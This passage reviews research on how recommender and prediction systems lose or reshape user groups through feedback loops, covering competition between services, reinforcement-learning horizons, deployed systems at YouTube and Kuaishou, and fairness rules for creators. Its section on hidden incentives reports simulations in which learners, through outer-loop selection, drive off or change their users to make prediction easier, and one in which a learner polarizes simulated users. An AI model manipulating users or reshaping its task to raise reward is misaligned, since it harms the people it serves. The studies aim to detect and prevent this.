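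The method protects the groups' shares only in the long run. In the paper's simulations of an approximate version, the shares drifted from the target at first, even when the permitted error was small. The method also treats the mix of potential newcomers as the fair mix. If members of a group never try the product because they have heard it doesn't work for them, the method keeps that group underrepresented. And because it uses only ratios, it can favour decisions that serve both groups equally badly.

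The biggest obstacle is that companies rarely know why people leave. Some methods try to learn the reasons during deployment, but the calculation requires knowing them in advance.

### When users can switch

In all these models, a person who leaves is gone. In the model of competing services by Dean and colleagues, each group instead divides its time among several services and gradually shifts toward those with lower loss for its members. The services retrain without knowing which groups their users belong to. A "group" can also be a type of task, since someone might use one chatbot for stories and another for homework.

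Suppose equal numbers of users want −1 and +1, and two services each minimize squared error. If both groups split their time evenly, both services predict 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. Nobody has a reason to move, but a small disturbance upsets the balance. Suppose the −1 group instead spends 55% of its time on service 1, and the +1 group spends 55% on service 2. Each round, each group multiplies the share of time it spends on each service by exp(−loss), then rescales the shares to total 100%.

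| Round | −1 group's time on service 1 | Service 1's answer | Service 2's answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 65% | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 85% | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99% | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 4 | nearly 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With one provider, the same kind of feedback drove one group out. Here it sorts the groups into two services that suit them perfectly.

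Neither step can raise average loss. It falls when users move toward services that suit them better, even if the services stay the same, and when services retrain, even if the users stay put. Dean and colleagues point out that k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, works the same way, with groups of users as the data points and services as the cluster centres. An arrangement in which each group uses a single service is stable if every group strictly prefers the service it has.

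Another simulation of the model used six racial groups from California census data, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. Three simulated services predicted people's commuting times. Each group started out split almost evenly among the services and ended up with a single one. Average loss fell throughout, but some groups' losses rose at times.

Real markets show some of this sorting. In figures that Dean and colleagues collect, Facebook's users are older than Snapchat's, and most people who stream music in China use Tencent. Friends, language and licensing could all produce the same pattern, so Dean and colleagues do not claim that retraining is the main cause. To test the theory, researchers would need to follow dissatisfied users from one service to the next.

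### Users who have nowhere better to go

Sorting works less well for users when there are fewer services than groups. Suppose there are two services and three groups of users: 45 want 0, another 45 want 1, and 10 want 6. In the best arrangement, one service answers 0.5 for the first two groups and the other answers 6. The average loss is 0.225, and the group of 10 has no loss.

But in another stable arrangement, the users who want 1 share a service with those who want 6. That service answers about 1.9 and the other answers 0. The users who want 1 have a loss of 0.83, and they stay because switching would raise it to 1. The group of 10 that wants 6 has a loss of nearly 17, and the average loss is about 2, nine times higher than in the best arrangement. Which arrangement develops depends on where users started. Dean and colleagues prove that a stable outcome can be worse than the best one by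 any factor.

A new service could fix this. The paper shows that if a service splits into two identical halves, the slightest difference between them sets off more sorting and lowers the average loss, unless every group on that service was already getting its ideal answer. In the example, one half would move to 1 and the other to 6, leaving everyone with no loss.

A real competitor, though, has to pay for data and staff before it has any customers, rather than starting with half of an existing company's users and a copy of its model. Suppose a single service has 99% of users who want −1 and 1% who want +1. Its average loss is only 0.04, but the minority's loss is 3.92. A competitor could serve the minority perfectly and still win only 1% of the market, which may not cover its costs. The theoretical model doesn't include these costs, and Dean and colleagues leave open how much data a new service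 would need.

Opting out altogether is another possibility, which they suggest modelling as an extra service that never changes. Suppose there is one real service for the two equal groups that want −1 and +1, and going without it means a loss of 1.5. If everyone uses it, it answers 0 and each user has a loss of 1, so they all stay. If it launches among the −1 group, it answers −1, and the +1 group stays away because using it would mean a loss of 4. Both outcomes are stable, and the second has the lower average loss (0.75 instead of 1, counting those who go without).

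### Users who are slow to switch

Switching takes effort, so people may put up with a service that is only slightly worse. In the two-service table above, each group's losses on the two services differ by 0.4 in round 0. If users switch only for an improvement of at least 0.5, nobody moves and the average loss stays at 0.99. If the groups had started with a 60/40 split instead, the difference would have been 0.8, enough to start the sorting. Average loss still never rises when switching takes effort, but it can stay high.

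*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users sometimes pick a favourite service out of loyalty, regardless of quality, and otherwise pick whichever has the lowest loss for them. It proves that if users choose out of loyalty at least half the time, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even when a single model could have served everyone well. In what the paper calls the overspecialization trap, each service learns only from the people who choose it, so it never gets the data it would need to attract anyone else.

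This matters little to users who already have a service that suits them. But if that service closes or raises its prices, they have to switch to one that has learned almost nothing about people like them.

Narang and colleagues suggest that a trapped service could improve by training on its competitors' predictions. They tested this with five simulated services that used census data to predict whether people in Alabama had jobs. One service, trained only on its own users, was right about 60% of the time across the whole population. When it also trained on competitors' predictions, taking the prediction for each person from the service that person preferred, its accuracy rose to about 78%, one percentage point below that of a model trained on everyone. In a related test, predictions about just 50 people were enough to reach roughly the same accuracy.

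The service in these tests knew which rival each person favoured, but the method still helped when a moderate number of guesses were wrong. It also needs a rival that serves the missing group well, so there is no good model to copy if every company has lost that group.

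## What changes when the learner uses reinforcement learning

Training that minimizes average loss can drive a group away, but it never selects a model for its effect on who will use the system later. A reinforcement learner that counts later rewards can select a model for that reason. Whether this helps a badly served group depends on how far into the future the learner counts rewards and on how reward is defined.

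### The loop as a decision problem

Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action changes the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. To represent the feedback loop, the state has to include the number of active users in each group. The action is the system's recommendation, and the reward might be the number of clicks. Group sizes follow the formula from Hashimoto and colleagues' model, except that retention now depends on the action.

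Suppose the company has already fixed its later actions, and each member of group k who is still there next round will bring in a total reward of Vₖ from then on. The best action now is the one that maximizes

N_A × (c_A + γ × ρ_A × V_A) + N_B × (c_B + γ × ρ_B × V_B)

where N is a group's size, c its click rate, ρ its retention rate and γ the discount factor. A myopic learner has γ = 0, so only the click rates remain. A learner with a longer horizon also counts the users who stay, but only for the reward they will bring. Nothing in the formula favours equal treatment.

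In a small example, a platform has 60 users in group A and 40 in group B. No new users join, and everyone sees the same item in each round. Item 1 gets clicks from 90% of group A and 30% of group B, and the same percentages stay on the platform after seeing it. Item 2 gets clicks from 64% of both groups. In the first round, item 1 would get 54 + 12 = 66 clicks and item 2 would get 64, so a myopic learner picks item 1, and group B shrinks from 40 users to 12.

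Over two rounds, the answer depends on the share of users who return after seeing item 2. That share can differ from the item's click rate, because people may skip an item and still come back.

| Plan for the two rounds | Total clicks if item 2 retains 95% | Total clicks if item 2 retains 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, then item 1 | 118.2 | 118.2 |
| Item 1, then item 2 | 108.2 | 108.2 |
| Item 2, then item 2 | 124.8 | 105.0 |
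| Item 2, then item 1 | 126.7 | 106.2 |

If the platform has to stick with one item, item 2 scores higher, 124.8 to 118.2, when it retains 95% of users. When it retains only 64%, item 1 is again better, 118.2 to 105.0. The two items break even at a retention rate of about 85%. A longer horizon therefore protects group B only when keeping B's users increases the platform's total reward.

If the platform can switch items between rounds, the best plan at 95% retention is to show item 2 first and item 1 second. Keeping group B after the second round has no value to the learner because there is no third round, so the plan gives the group up at the end. A platform that made a new two-round plan every round would never switch to item 1. Item 2 leaves the groups in a ratio of 60 to 40, so each new plan would start with item 2 again.

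Keeping a group can also be unprofitable because its members bring the company less money. Suppose a click from group B earns half as much advertising money as one from group A. Even at 95% retention, showing item 1 twice now earns 110.4 units, while the best plan that starts with item 2 earns 108.2. Over many rounds, item 2 would again earn more, but partly because it also keeps more of group A.

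### When looking ahead makes things worse

So far the reward has been the total number of clicks, which falls when people leave. Many measures of success are rates instead. If the platform shows item 1 twice, the number of clicks falls from 66 the first time to 52 the second, but the click rate rises from 66% to 79% because most of the people who didn't click have left.

Planning ahead can therefore hurt the smaller group. Suppose item 2 gets clicks from 67% of both groups. A myopic learner picks item 2 because item 1 gets only 66% overall, and group B gets the same service as group A. A learner that adds up click rates over two rounds picks item 1, because 66% followed by 79% gives a higher total than 67% twice. It loses one percentage point in the first round, but its users are more likely to click in the second.

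A learner with a long horizon may also change the users who stay. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes earlier work by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple reinforcement learner, recommending political content to simulated users, learned to polarize them. Sparr built a similar simulation to show that someone could do this deliberately, but does not argue that any platform does. Like De Pasquale and colleagues' opinion model, these simulations concern changes in what users want, not the loss of a group.

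### Learners that should not look ahead but do

A company might try to avoid these problems by making its learner myopic, so that it optimizes only immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues show that setting the discount factor γ to zero does not guarantee this.

An incentive can be present without the learner being able to discover it. For example, a click predictor may have an incentive to drive off hard-to-predict users, but if it is trained only on its current users, it can't learn that losing some of them would be beneficial. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the company keeps the same measure of success.

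One change is population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once. After a set interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This outer loop selects copies that scored well, even if they did so by making their own task easier.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to detect this. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it makes the other number exactly zero in the next step, so the model can predict it perfectly. A model fails if it learns to make this worse guess.

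The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A myopic learner should therefore always defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the learner gives up reward now to improve its later situation.

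Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training often failed them, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. A large population is more likely to contain a few copies that happen to cooperate, and frequent replacement gives them more opportunities to spread.

Failures occurred even when the interval was a single step, too short for any later benefit to affect the outer loop's selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favors cooperation because of a correlation instead. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to have a higher reward when the copies are compared.

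The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With γ = 0, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It had mostly cooperated after cooperating, which gave a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, which gave −0.5, so defecting did not look better. Without a specially chosen starting point, Q-learning always learned to defect.

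### Swapping environments, and where it fails

The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and swaps them between copies at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner in that environment gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours learners that do this.

In the two tests, this eliminated majority cooperation in Q-learning and brought population-based training close to the results of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with replacement at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

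Krueger and colleagues then tried it on a simulated news recommender with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. Members of more loyal types visit more often. A type's loyalty rises or falls with how much it likes the article at the top, and seeing an article increases a type's interest in that topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, and population-based training selects copies of the network by accuracy.

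Users drifted toward a single type within a few hundred steps. The simulation's rules made some drift inevitable, but population-based training sped it up and made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. Below 60%, those from population-based training had changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive to change users.

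Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift here. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge, and what works for one set of users stops working for another. The same would presumably happen if a company rotated models among real markets with different users.

The experiment supports the claim that choosing models by accuracy can make a user base narrow faster, if users respond as assumed. The user types are abstract, and the effect depended on users' loyalty changing faster than their interests.

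### When a bad recommendation ends the visit

In the two-item example, the learner knew how many users each group had and how each would respond. A real recommender may have to work out what kind of user it has, and may lose the user while doing so. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem. A bandit is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the option it picked.

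In the model, users arrive one at a time, and the system doesn't know their type. It recommends one category after another, such as economics or sports. A click earns a reward of 1, and the user stays for another recommendation. A user who doesn't click may leave for good. The system's return from a user is the number of clicks before the user leaves.

If all users are of one type, the best category is the one with the highest value of

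click rate / (departure rate after a miss × (1 − click rate))

A category with a 50% click rate that loses half of the users who don't click yields an expected 2 clicks per user before they leave. One with a 40% click rate that loses only a fifth of them yields about 3.3. The category with the lower click rate is better because it drives away fewer users.

Ben-Porat and colleagues assume, in their model with two types of users, that everyone leaves at the first recommendation they don't click. The system can therefore learn about a user's type only from clicks. In their example, 40% of users are type x and 60% are type y. Type x users click on category 1 50% of the time and category 2 40% of the time, while type y users click on them 28% and 39% of the time. The best policy recommends category 2 for the first six rounds and category 1 from the seventh, because each click on category 2 makes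 it more likely that the user is type x. But only about one user in 270 reaches the seventh round, so almost all type x users leave without seeing the category they prefer.

Sometimes the best policy never adapts at all. Suppose the types have these click rates:

| | Type x, 80% of arrivals | Type y, 20% of arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Category 2 | 20% | 50% |

Always recommending category 1 yields 1.5 clicks per user of type x and 0.11 per user of type y, or 1.22 on average. Always recommending category 2 yields 0.25 and 1, or 0.4 on average. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that one of these two policies is the best possible whenever both types click on their preferred category more often than either type clicks on its less preferred one. Here the best policy is to always recommend category 1. A click on category 1 makes it more likely that the user is type x, so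 switching to category 2 would not increase expected clicks, and most users of type y leave before they click at all.

Type y also supplies less data. Its members see 1.1 recommendations each before leaving, compared with 2.5 for type x, so type y makes up 20% of arrivals but 10% of the recorded interactions. In this model, a system with a long horizon can still serve the minority badly, because it loses few clicks when they leave.

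### What the regret bound covers

Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider a system that starts with no information about the click rates or the mix of types. Their algorithm compares a small set of policies, each of which recommends one category for a fixed number of rounds and then switches to the other. It favours policies that have earned the most so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

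Regret measures the learner's performance as the number of clicks it loses compared with a system that used the best policy from the start. After T users, expected regret is at most a constant times √T × ln T. The bound on average regret per user therefore shrinks as T grows, by a factor of nearly seven between 10,000 and a million users.

This guarantee covers total clicks. It doesn't limit how badly the system may serve one type, because the best policy may itself serve that type badly. In the example above, a system with zero regret would get 0.11 clicks from each user of type y when it could have gotten 1. Even if the best policy served everyone well, the system could serve a rare type badly without adding much to total regret.

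The model also keeps the mix of arrivals fixed, so new users of type y keep coming in the same proportion even though earlier ones left quickly. It therefore covers how bad recommendations lead to shorter visits and less data, but not how they might reduce the group's arrivals. The departure rule is an assumption, not a finding about real users.

### Do deployed recommenders look ahead?

De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning methods for recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, but papers from YouTube and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, show that both have used reinforcement learning in their main products. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily optimize for long-term outcomes.

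YouTube was using reinforcement learning to recommend videos by 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls its system from that year the cleanest public case of the method in a production recommender. The learned policy only picked candidates from a catalogue of about a million videos, and other parts of the system decided which of them users saw. YouTube judged the policy by the time people spent watching.

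*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system with more influence. YouTube uses it to order the videos on its Watch page, and later on its Home and Shorts pages, through reinforcement learning. The reward is users' satisfaction with what they watch, summed over later visits with a discount factor. The system learns from the results of its own recommendations over the past few days, so it can learn little about effects that take months to appear.

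Wu and colleagues also estimate the value of a user who leaves a page without clicking, since that user may return through another page. When they set this value to zero in a test, satisfaction from the Watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but YouTube's overall measure fell by 0.46%. This is evidence that a narrow reward can lead a recommender to improve its own page while making the rest of the site worse, although leaving a page is very different from leaving YouTube.

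Kuaishou replaced more of its older system with a single model that generates recommendations directly and, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), handled about a quarter of requests in its two main apps. During training, the model proposes many videos for a user, and a second model scores each one by predicted clicks, likes, viewing and similar behaviour. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to propose the higher-scoring ones. The score covers one video at a time, so the horizon is in effect a single step. Adding this score as a reward raised the time people spent in the two apps by 0.26% and 0.22%.

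OneRec's successor, OneRec-V2, learns from what users do. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), it compares how long someone watched a video with how long that person watched earlier videos of similar length. Views in the top quarter count as successes, views that drew a "dislike" count as failures, and the rest are left out of training. Kuaishou designed the comparison to correct for video length. It may also keep people who watch briefly from scoring worse than people who watch for hours, but a group with fewer users still supplies fewer examples. The report acknowledges that the reward links short-term behaviour to long-term value by fixed rules, and that the model doesn't optimize long-term value directly.

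### Retention as a test result

If companies rewarded retention directly, losing a group of users would count against the learner. This does happen, but the examples are narrow. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 Kuaishou system for increasing user retention, and class it with deployed systems that tune the weights in a hand-designed ranking formula. *SaFRO* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for Kuaishou's video search, lists two earlier algorithms built for retention. It compares methods by simulating whether users return the next day, before testing on real users.

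Other companies use partial substitutes. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify that began with a general reinforcement learning model and simplified it. An existing model predicts whether a user will try a recommended item, and a second model forecasts how strong a listening habit will follow. The paper says companies in the industry commonly predict only brief engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) aims for satisfaction within a single session and describes a switch to reinforcement learning as costly and risky.

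More often, papers report retention as a result measured after training. Kuaishou reports that the first OneRec system raised LT7, its seven-day retention measure, by 0.05% and 0.08% in its two main apps. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), a method that rewards lasting relationships between viewers and video makers raised weekly retention by 0.021% in a test on 20% of users. *ConAlign* (2026) calls retention "notoriously difficult to improve" in mature recommenders.

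Older designs with separate retrieval and ranking stages also remain in use. *SWIM* (2026) kept those stages in Kuaishou's main feed and tested a new way to choose among about 70 candidate lists. Retention rose by 0.048%. Such small percentages matter to Kuaishou because it averaged 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026).

De Pasquale and colleagues' description is therefore out of date for reinforcement learning at these two companies, but more accurate for systems that reward retention directly. The published examples come from a handful of large platforms, so they can't show how common either practice is elsewhere.

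Testing takes some later effects into account even when the model doesn't. A company that tries several versions for a week and keeps the one with the best retention is running an outer loop, much like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Retention is a safer basis for this choice than accuracy or click rate, because losing users lowers it. But retention is still an average, so a gain of 0.05% could mean that it rose by 0.1% for 98% of users and fell by 2.4% for the other 2%. The YouTube and OneRec papers report their test results for all users together, so they can't show whether any demographic group became more likely to leave.

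## Recommender systems: unequal recommendations, departing users and departing creators

Researchers often use simulations to study how recommendations change who stays on a platform. De Pasquale and colleagues give two examples. In the first, users leave because they get fewer recommendations. In the second, a creator leaves for lack of viewers, so a small audience loses the content it liked best.

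### How newcomers compound a small difference

In one variant of Pagan and colleagues' simulation, users in Group 1 have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and users in Group 2 have a 50% chance. Group 1 starts with 495 users and Group 2 with 505. Users who get no recommendation leave, and their replacements join each group in proportion to its current share of users.

In the first round, about 550 people leave, 297 of them from Group 1, where 198 remain. Of the 550 newcomers, 49.5%, or 272, join Group 1. The group therefore has 198 + 272 = 470 users on average after one round, a loss of 25.

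If Group 1's share is s, it is expected to change by −0.1 × s × (1 − s) each round, where 0.1 is the difference between the two groups' chances. Nothing in the formula stops the share from falling toward zero. If every round goes as expected, Group 1 has about 263 users after 10 rounds, 113 after 20 and 43 after 30. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, by contrast, a constant number of newcomers keeps every group from disappearing.

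De Pasquale and colleagues nevertheless describe the mix as settling with one group reduced to a small fraction. The original simulation by Pagan and colleagues does settle, because a user's interest is a lasting trait. Interested users always get a recommendation and never leave, so the mix stops changing once only they remain. The difference between the groups was also much larger, with average interest of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other on a scale from 0 to 1.

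If 40% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2 were permanently interested and everyone else left after one round, Group 1 would shrink from 495 to about 430 members and stay there. With the same 10-percentage-point difference, a group can therefore lose 13% of its members or nearly all of them, depending on whether users face a new risk of leaving in every round.

If the platform gave both groups the same chance after round 10, Group 1 would not recover. Each group would lose the same fraction of its members and newcomers would join in the existing proportions, so Group 1 would stay at about 263. To recover, Group 1 would need better odds than Group 2 for a while. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a system planning for the long term may provide those odds, even though this reduces engagement at first.

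The simulation covers the link from unequal recommendations to a changed user base. It leaves out retraining, since the 40% and 50% never change.

### When a small audience loses its creator

Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish fairness to the people who use recommendations from fairness to the people who provide the content. The second example by De Pasquale and colleagues connects the two. It has three audiences and three creators. The table shows how relevant each creator's work is to each audience.

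| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Audience 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Audience 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each user sees one creator's work. A platform that maximizes relevance shows Creator 1 to the two large audiences and Creator 2 to the small one. Every recommendation has a relevance of 0.9, so a check of recommendation quality would show no difference between the three audiences.

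Creators, however, stay only if enough people see their work. A creator's exposure is their share of all recommendations, and their chance of staying is

1 / (1 + exp(−100 × (exposure − 0.1)))

A creator's chance of staying is 50% at an exposure of 10% and 88% at 12%. Creator 2 gets only 10 of the 210 recommendations, an exposure of 4.8%, so its chance of staying is about 0.5%. When Creator 2 leaves, the best relevance available to the small audience drops from 0.9 to 0.2, while the large audiences lose nothing.

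The small audience sees its favourite creator every time, but it has too few members to keep that creator on the platform. This harm can happen even when the predictions are good and the model has enough training data. If some of those members then left, a successor to Creator 2 would have even fewer viewers, though the example does not include that step. The example's 10% threshold is an assumption about creators.

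### Minimum exposure and minimum opportunity

The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum exposure. With a minimum of 12%, each creator needs about 25 of the 210 recommendations. Creator 2 already has 10 from the small audience. The platform can add the other 15 with the least loss of relevance by showing Creator 2 to some members of Audience 2, which loses 0.5 per recommendation. But Creator 3 also needs 25 recommendations, and each of these loses 0.9 because the large audiences have no interest in Creator 3's work.

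A minimum opportunity rule accounts for demand by requiring each creator's number of recommendations to be at least a fixed fraction of the creator's relevance summed over all users. These sums are 182 for Creator 1, 59 for Creator 2 and 1 for Creator 3. With a fraction of 0.43, Creator 2 again needs about 25 recommendations, but Creator 3 needs less than one.

| Rule | Recommendations for Creator 2 | Recommendations for Creator 3 | Total relevance now | Creator 2's chance of staying |
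|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 189 | 0.5% |
| Minimum exposure of 12% | 25 | 25 | 159 | 88% |
| Minimum opportunity of 0.43 | 25 | less than 1 | 181 | 89% |

Both rules keep the small audience's creator on the platform, but minimum exposure reduces relevance almost four times as much, and three quarters of that reduction comes from promoting Creator 3. De Pasquale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their simulation. They also describe a third kind of rule, based on impact, which sets a minimum for clicks or other engagement instead of recommendations. It is usually the most demanding, since a creator with little appeal needs many recommendations to get a given number of clicks.

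The opportunity rule has its own weakness. Unlike a minimum exposure, it depends on relevance, which a real platform has to estimate. If a platform with little data on Creator 2 estimates that creator's relevance to Audience 2 at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the creator's total falls from 59 to 29. The rule then requires only about 12 recommendations, and Creator 2 very probably leaves. De Pasquale and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that models trained on usage logs can underestimate niche interests and little-seen creators.

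There are other reasons to protect unpopular creators. Creator 3 might be the only source of some political viewpoint, or might improve with early support. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore do not recommend one rule for every platform.

### Boosting creators who are behind

A platform can apply an exposure target to the total over a week or a month rather than to every ranking. A news site may have more sports readers at weekends and more political readers before an election, so it can give a group of articles more exposure on the days when they are in demand.

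De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple way to steer toward such a target. Before each ranking, the system works out how much exposure each group of items would have by now if exposure had built up evenly. Items from groups that are behind get extra points:

adjusted score = relevance + g × shortfall

The setting g controls how strongly the system reacts to a shortfall in exposure. Suppose a group should get 70 units of exposure over seven days. After three days it should have 30 units but has 18, so its shortfall is 12. With g = 0.02, its items get a boost of 0.24, so one with a relevance of 0.5 ranks above an unboosted item with 0.7. A group that is ahead of schedule gets no boost.

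Engineers call this proportional control. It began as a rule of thumb, but later work derived it from the problem of maximizing relevance subject to exposure targets. In that derivation, the boost acts as a penalty for missing the target, and the system updates that penalty after each ranking. The calculation is fast enough for a live service.

One drawback of the formula is that a group needing constant help always stays below its target, because only a shortfall produces a boost. If the group in the example needs a boost of 0.24 all week to gain 10 units a day, it finishes about 12 units short. Raising g to 0.1 cuts the shortfall to 2.4 units but makes the ranking react more sharply to every small delay. A platform using the rule to keep creators from leaving would have to set its target somewhat above the level they need.

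Even exposure that meets the target may come too late. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025) analysed viewing logs from the short-video platform Kuaishou in *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation*. In both datasets, more than 90% of videos reached peak engagement within seven days. For less popular videos, the amount of each video that people watched was 47% lower in the declining phase than in the growth phase in one dataset, and 17% lower in the other. A boost in the second week may therefore go to videos that few people still want to watch.

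The decline was observed in the field, but some of it could come from Kuaishou's choices about which users to show older videos to. Lu and colleagues tested their remedy only in simulation. They used reinforcement learning to train a recommender that takes a video's age into account, and on one dataset its simulated sessions lasted 10.5% longer than those of the best competing method. Their fairness measure compares popular videos with unpopular ones, so it doesn't show whether any demographic group of creators benefits.

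### Fairness rules in connection recommendations

A social network recommends users to each other, so being shown to others is part of the service each user receives. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a feature like "People you may know". Most of the researchers worked at LinkedIn at the time.

The simulated network had 1,000 members, 65% from a majority group and 35% from a minority. Majority members began with 30% more connections on average. Members viewed lists of 20 suggested members and connected with some of them. Those with larger networks viewed lists more often and were more likely to connect. Pairs with shared connections or similar characteristics were also more likely to connect. The ranking never used group membership directly, but all these factors favoured the majority.

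Without a fairness rule, majority members received 75.5% of the exposure, though they made up 65% of the population. After 2,500 steps, they had 60% more connections than minority members instead of 30%. Within each group, members who started with large networks tended to gain the most.

Akpinar and colleagues then tested two rules:

- Exposure parity gives the average member of each group the same exposure in every list, counting higher positions for more.
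- Utility parity gives the average member of each group the same expected number of new connections from appearing in each list.

Both rules slowed the growth of the gap, but neither stopped it. Compared with no rule, minority members ended up with 2.1 more connections on average under exposure parity and 2.6 more under utility parity. The median gain was one connection under both rules.

Utility parity nearly met its own goal. Of the recommended people who gained a connection, 65.4% belonged to the majority. But each connection also benefits the person who viewed the list, and about 72% of those viewers came from the majority, because majority members viewed lists more often and connected with more of the people they saw. The majority's share was 68.7% when both people in each new connection are counted. The gap kept growing, though someone auditing only the lists would have judged the system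 almost perfectly fair.

A simpler mathematical model shows why equal exposure can fail even when nobody looks more often than anyone else. New members arrive one at a time, 35% of them from the minority, and each makes exactly one connection. Suppose that a suggested connection succeeds 70% of the time within a group and 30% of the time across groups, and that the system keeps making suggestions until one succeeds. Under exposure parity, 35% of suggestions are minority members. A minority newcomer then connects within the minority with probability

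(0.35 × 0.7) / (0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.3) = 56%

The same calculation gives a 19% chance that a majority newcomer connects with someone from the minority. Overall, minority members make up about 32% of the people newcomers connect with and 35% of the newcomers themselves, or 33.3% of both together. Equality would require this combined share to be 35%. With no rule, it settles at about 32.2%, so exposure parity removes roughly two fifths of the shortfall.

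Akpinar and colleagues prove that a rule can reach 35% in this model if it keeps adjusting the recommendations to the current state of the network. Their main simulation suggests that these adjustments would not be enough on a platform where one group also views recommendations more often. Such a platform would need to change who sees recommendations as well as who appears in them.

Nobody leaves the network in either model, so the results show how a gap in benefits can grow under a fairness rule, but not whether people with fewer connections would quit. The results also depend on the assumption that well-connected members keep looking for new contacts, though Akpinar and colleagues point out that some people with large networks might instead wait for others to approach them.

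### What platform data show

Field data are some evidence that people who benefit less are more likely to leave. On the commercial music platform that Shashidhar and colleagues studied, close to half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with mostly popular tastes. A listener counted as niche if at least 70% of their activity involved niche items, and as having left after 30 days without activity.

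If a fifth of a platform's users had niche tastes and nobody new joined, departures at these rates would reduce that share to a seventh. In the logs, users who left had tended to click on items further down the recommendation list, so they may have left because the system did not rank the items they wanted highest.

This is only a correlation. People with niche tastes might use several music services, or listen less regularly, for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. Shashidhar and colleagues also fitted their model to the logs and found that it headed toward losing the niche audience, but this long-run result is a simulation. In further experiments with the model, equalizing error rates between the two audiences reduced the problem.

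In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested whether better exposure keeps candidates from leaving Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and can message them. They first found that candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, as Kishimoto and colleagues had found on a dating platform. They then changed the ranking for a random half of about 6,000 recruiters for four weeks in late 2025. The new ranking boosted candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages and had a reasonable chance of matching with the company. The boost shrank as a candidate appeared near the top of more lists.

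Candidates who appeared in the new rankings had about 4% lower odds of leaving, defined as not logging in during the four weeks. The p-value was 0.13, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% lower odds to 1% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect was larger for candidates who had not appeared in any recruiter's list during the previous four weeks, at about 15% lower odds, but this was also inconclusive. Ute and colleagues found no sign that the change drove companies away.

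The experiment may understate the effect. Because it assigned recruiters rather than candidates to the two rankings, about two thirds of the candidates in each group also appeared in the other group's lists. Among candidates who appeared in only one group's lists, the odds of leaving were 5% lower with the new ranking, but the p-value in this smaller sample was 0.22. Four weeks is also a short time for candidates to give up on a job site.

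These results bear on the link between poor service and departure. Neither paper compares users by age or gender, or shows that a recommender became worse for a group after its members left. Shashidhar and colleagues' logs come closest to a test of this decline because they cover both recommendations and departures, but testing the whole loop would require tracking recommendation quality for the remaining niche listeners through several rounds of retraining.

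Akpinar and colleagues describe a 2021 simulation by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer that repeatedly re-ranked music recommendations to reduce a gender imbalance. Over time, the recommender began to produce fairer recommendations by itself. A feedback loop can therefore reinforce a correction as well as a bias, at least if listeners respond as the simulation assumes.

### Who bears the cost of diversity

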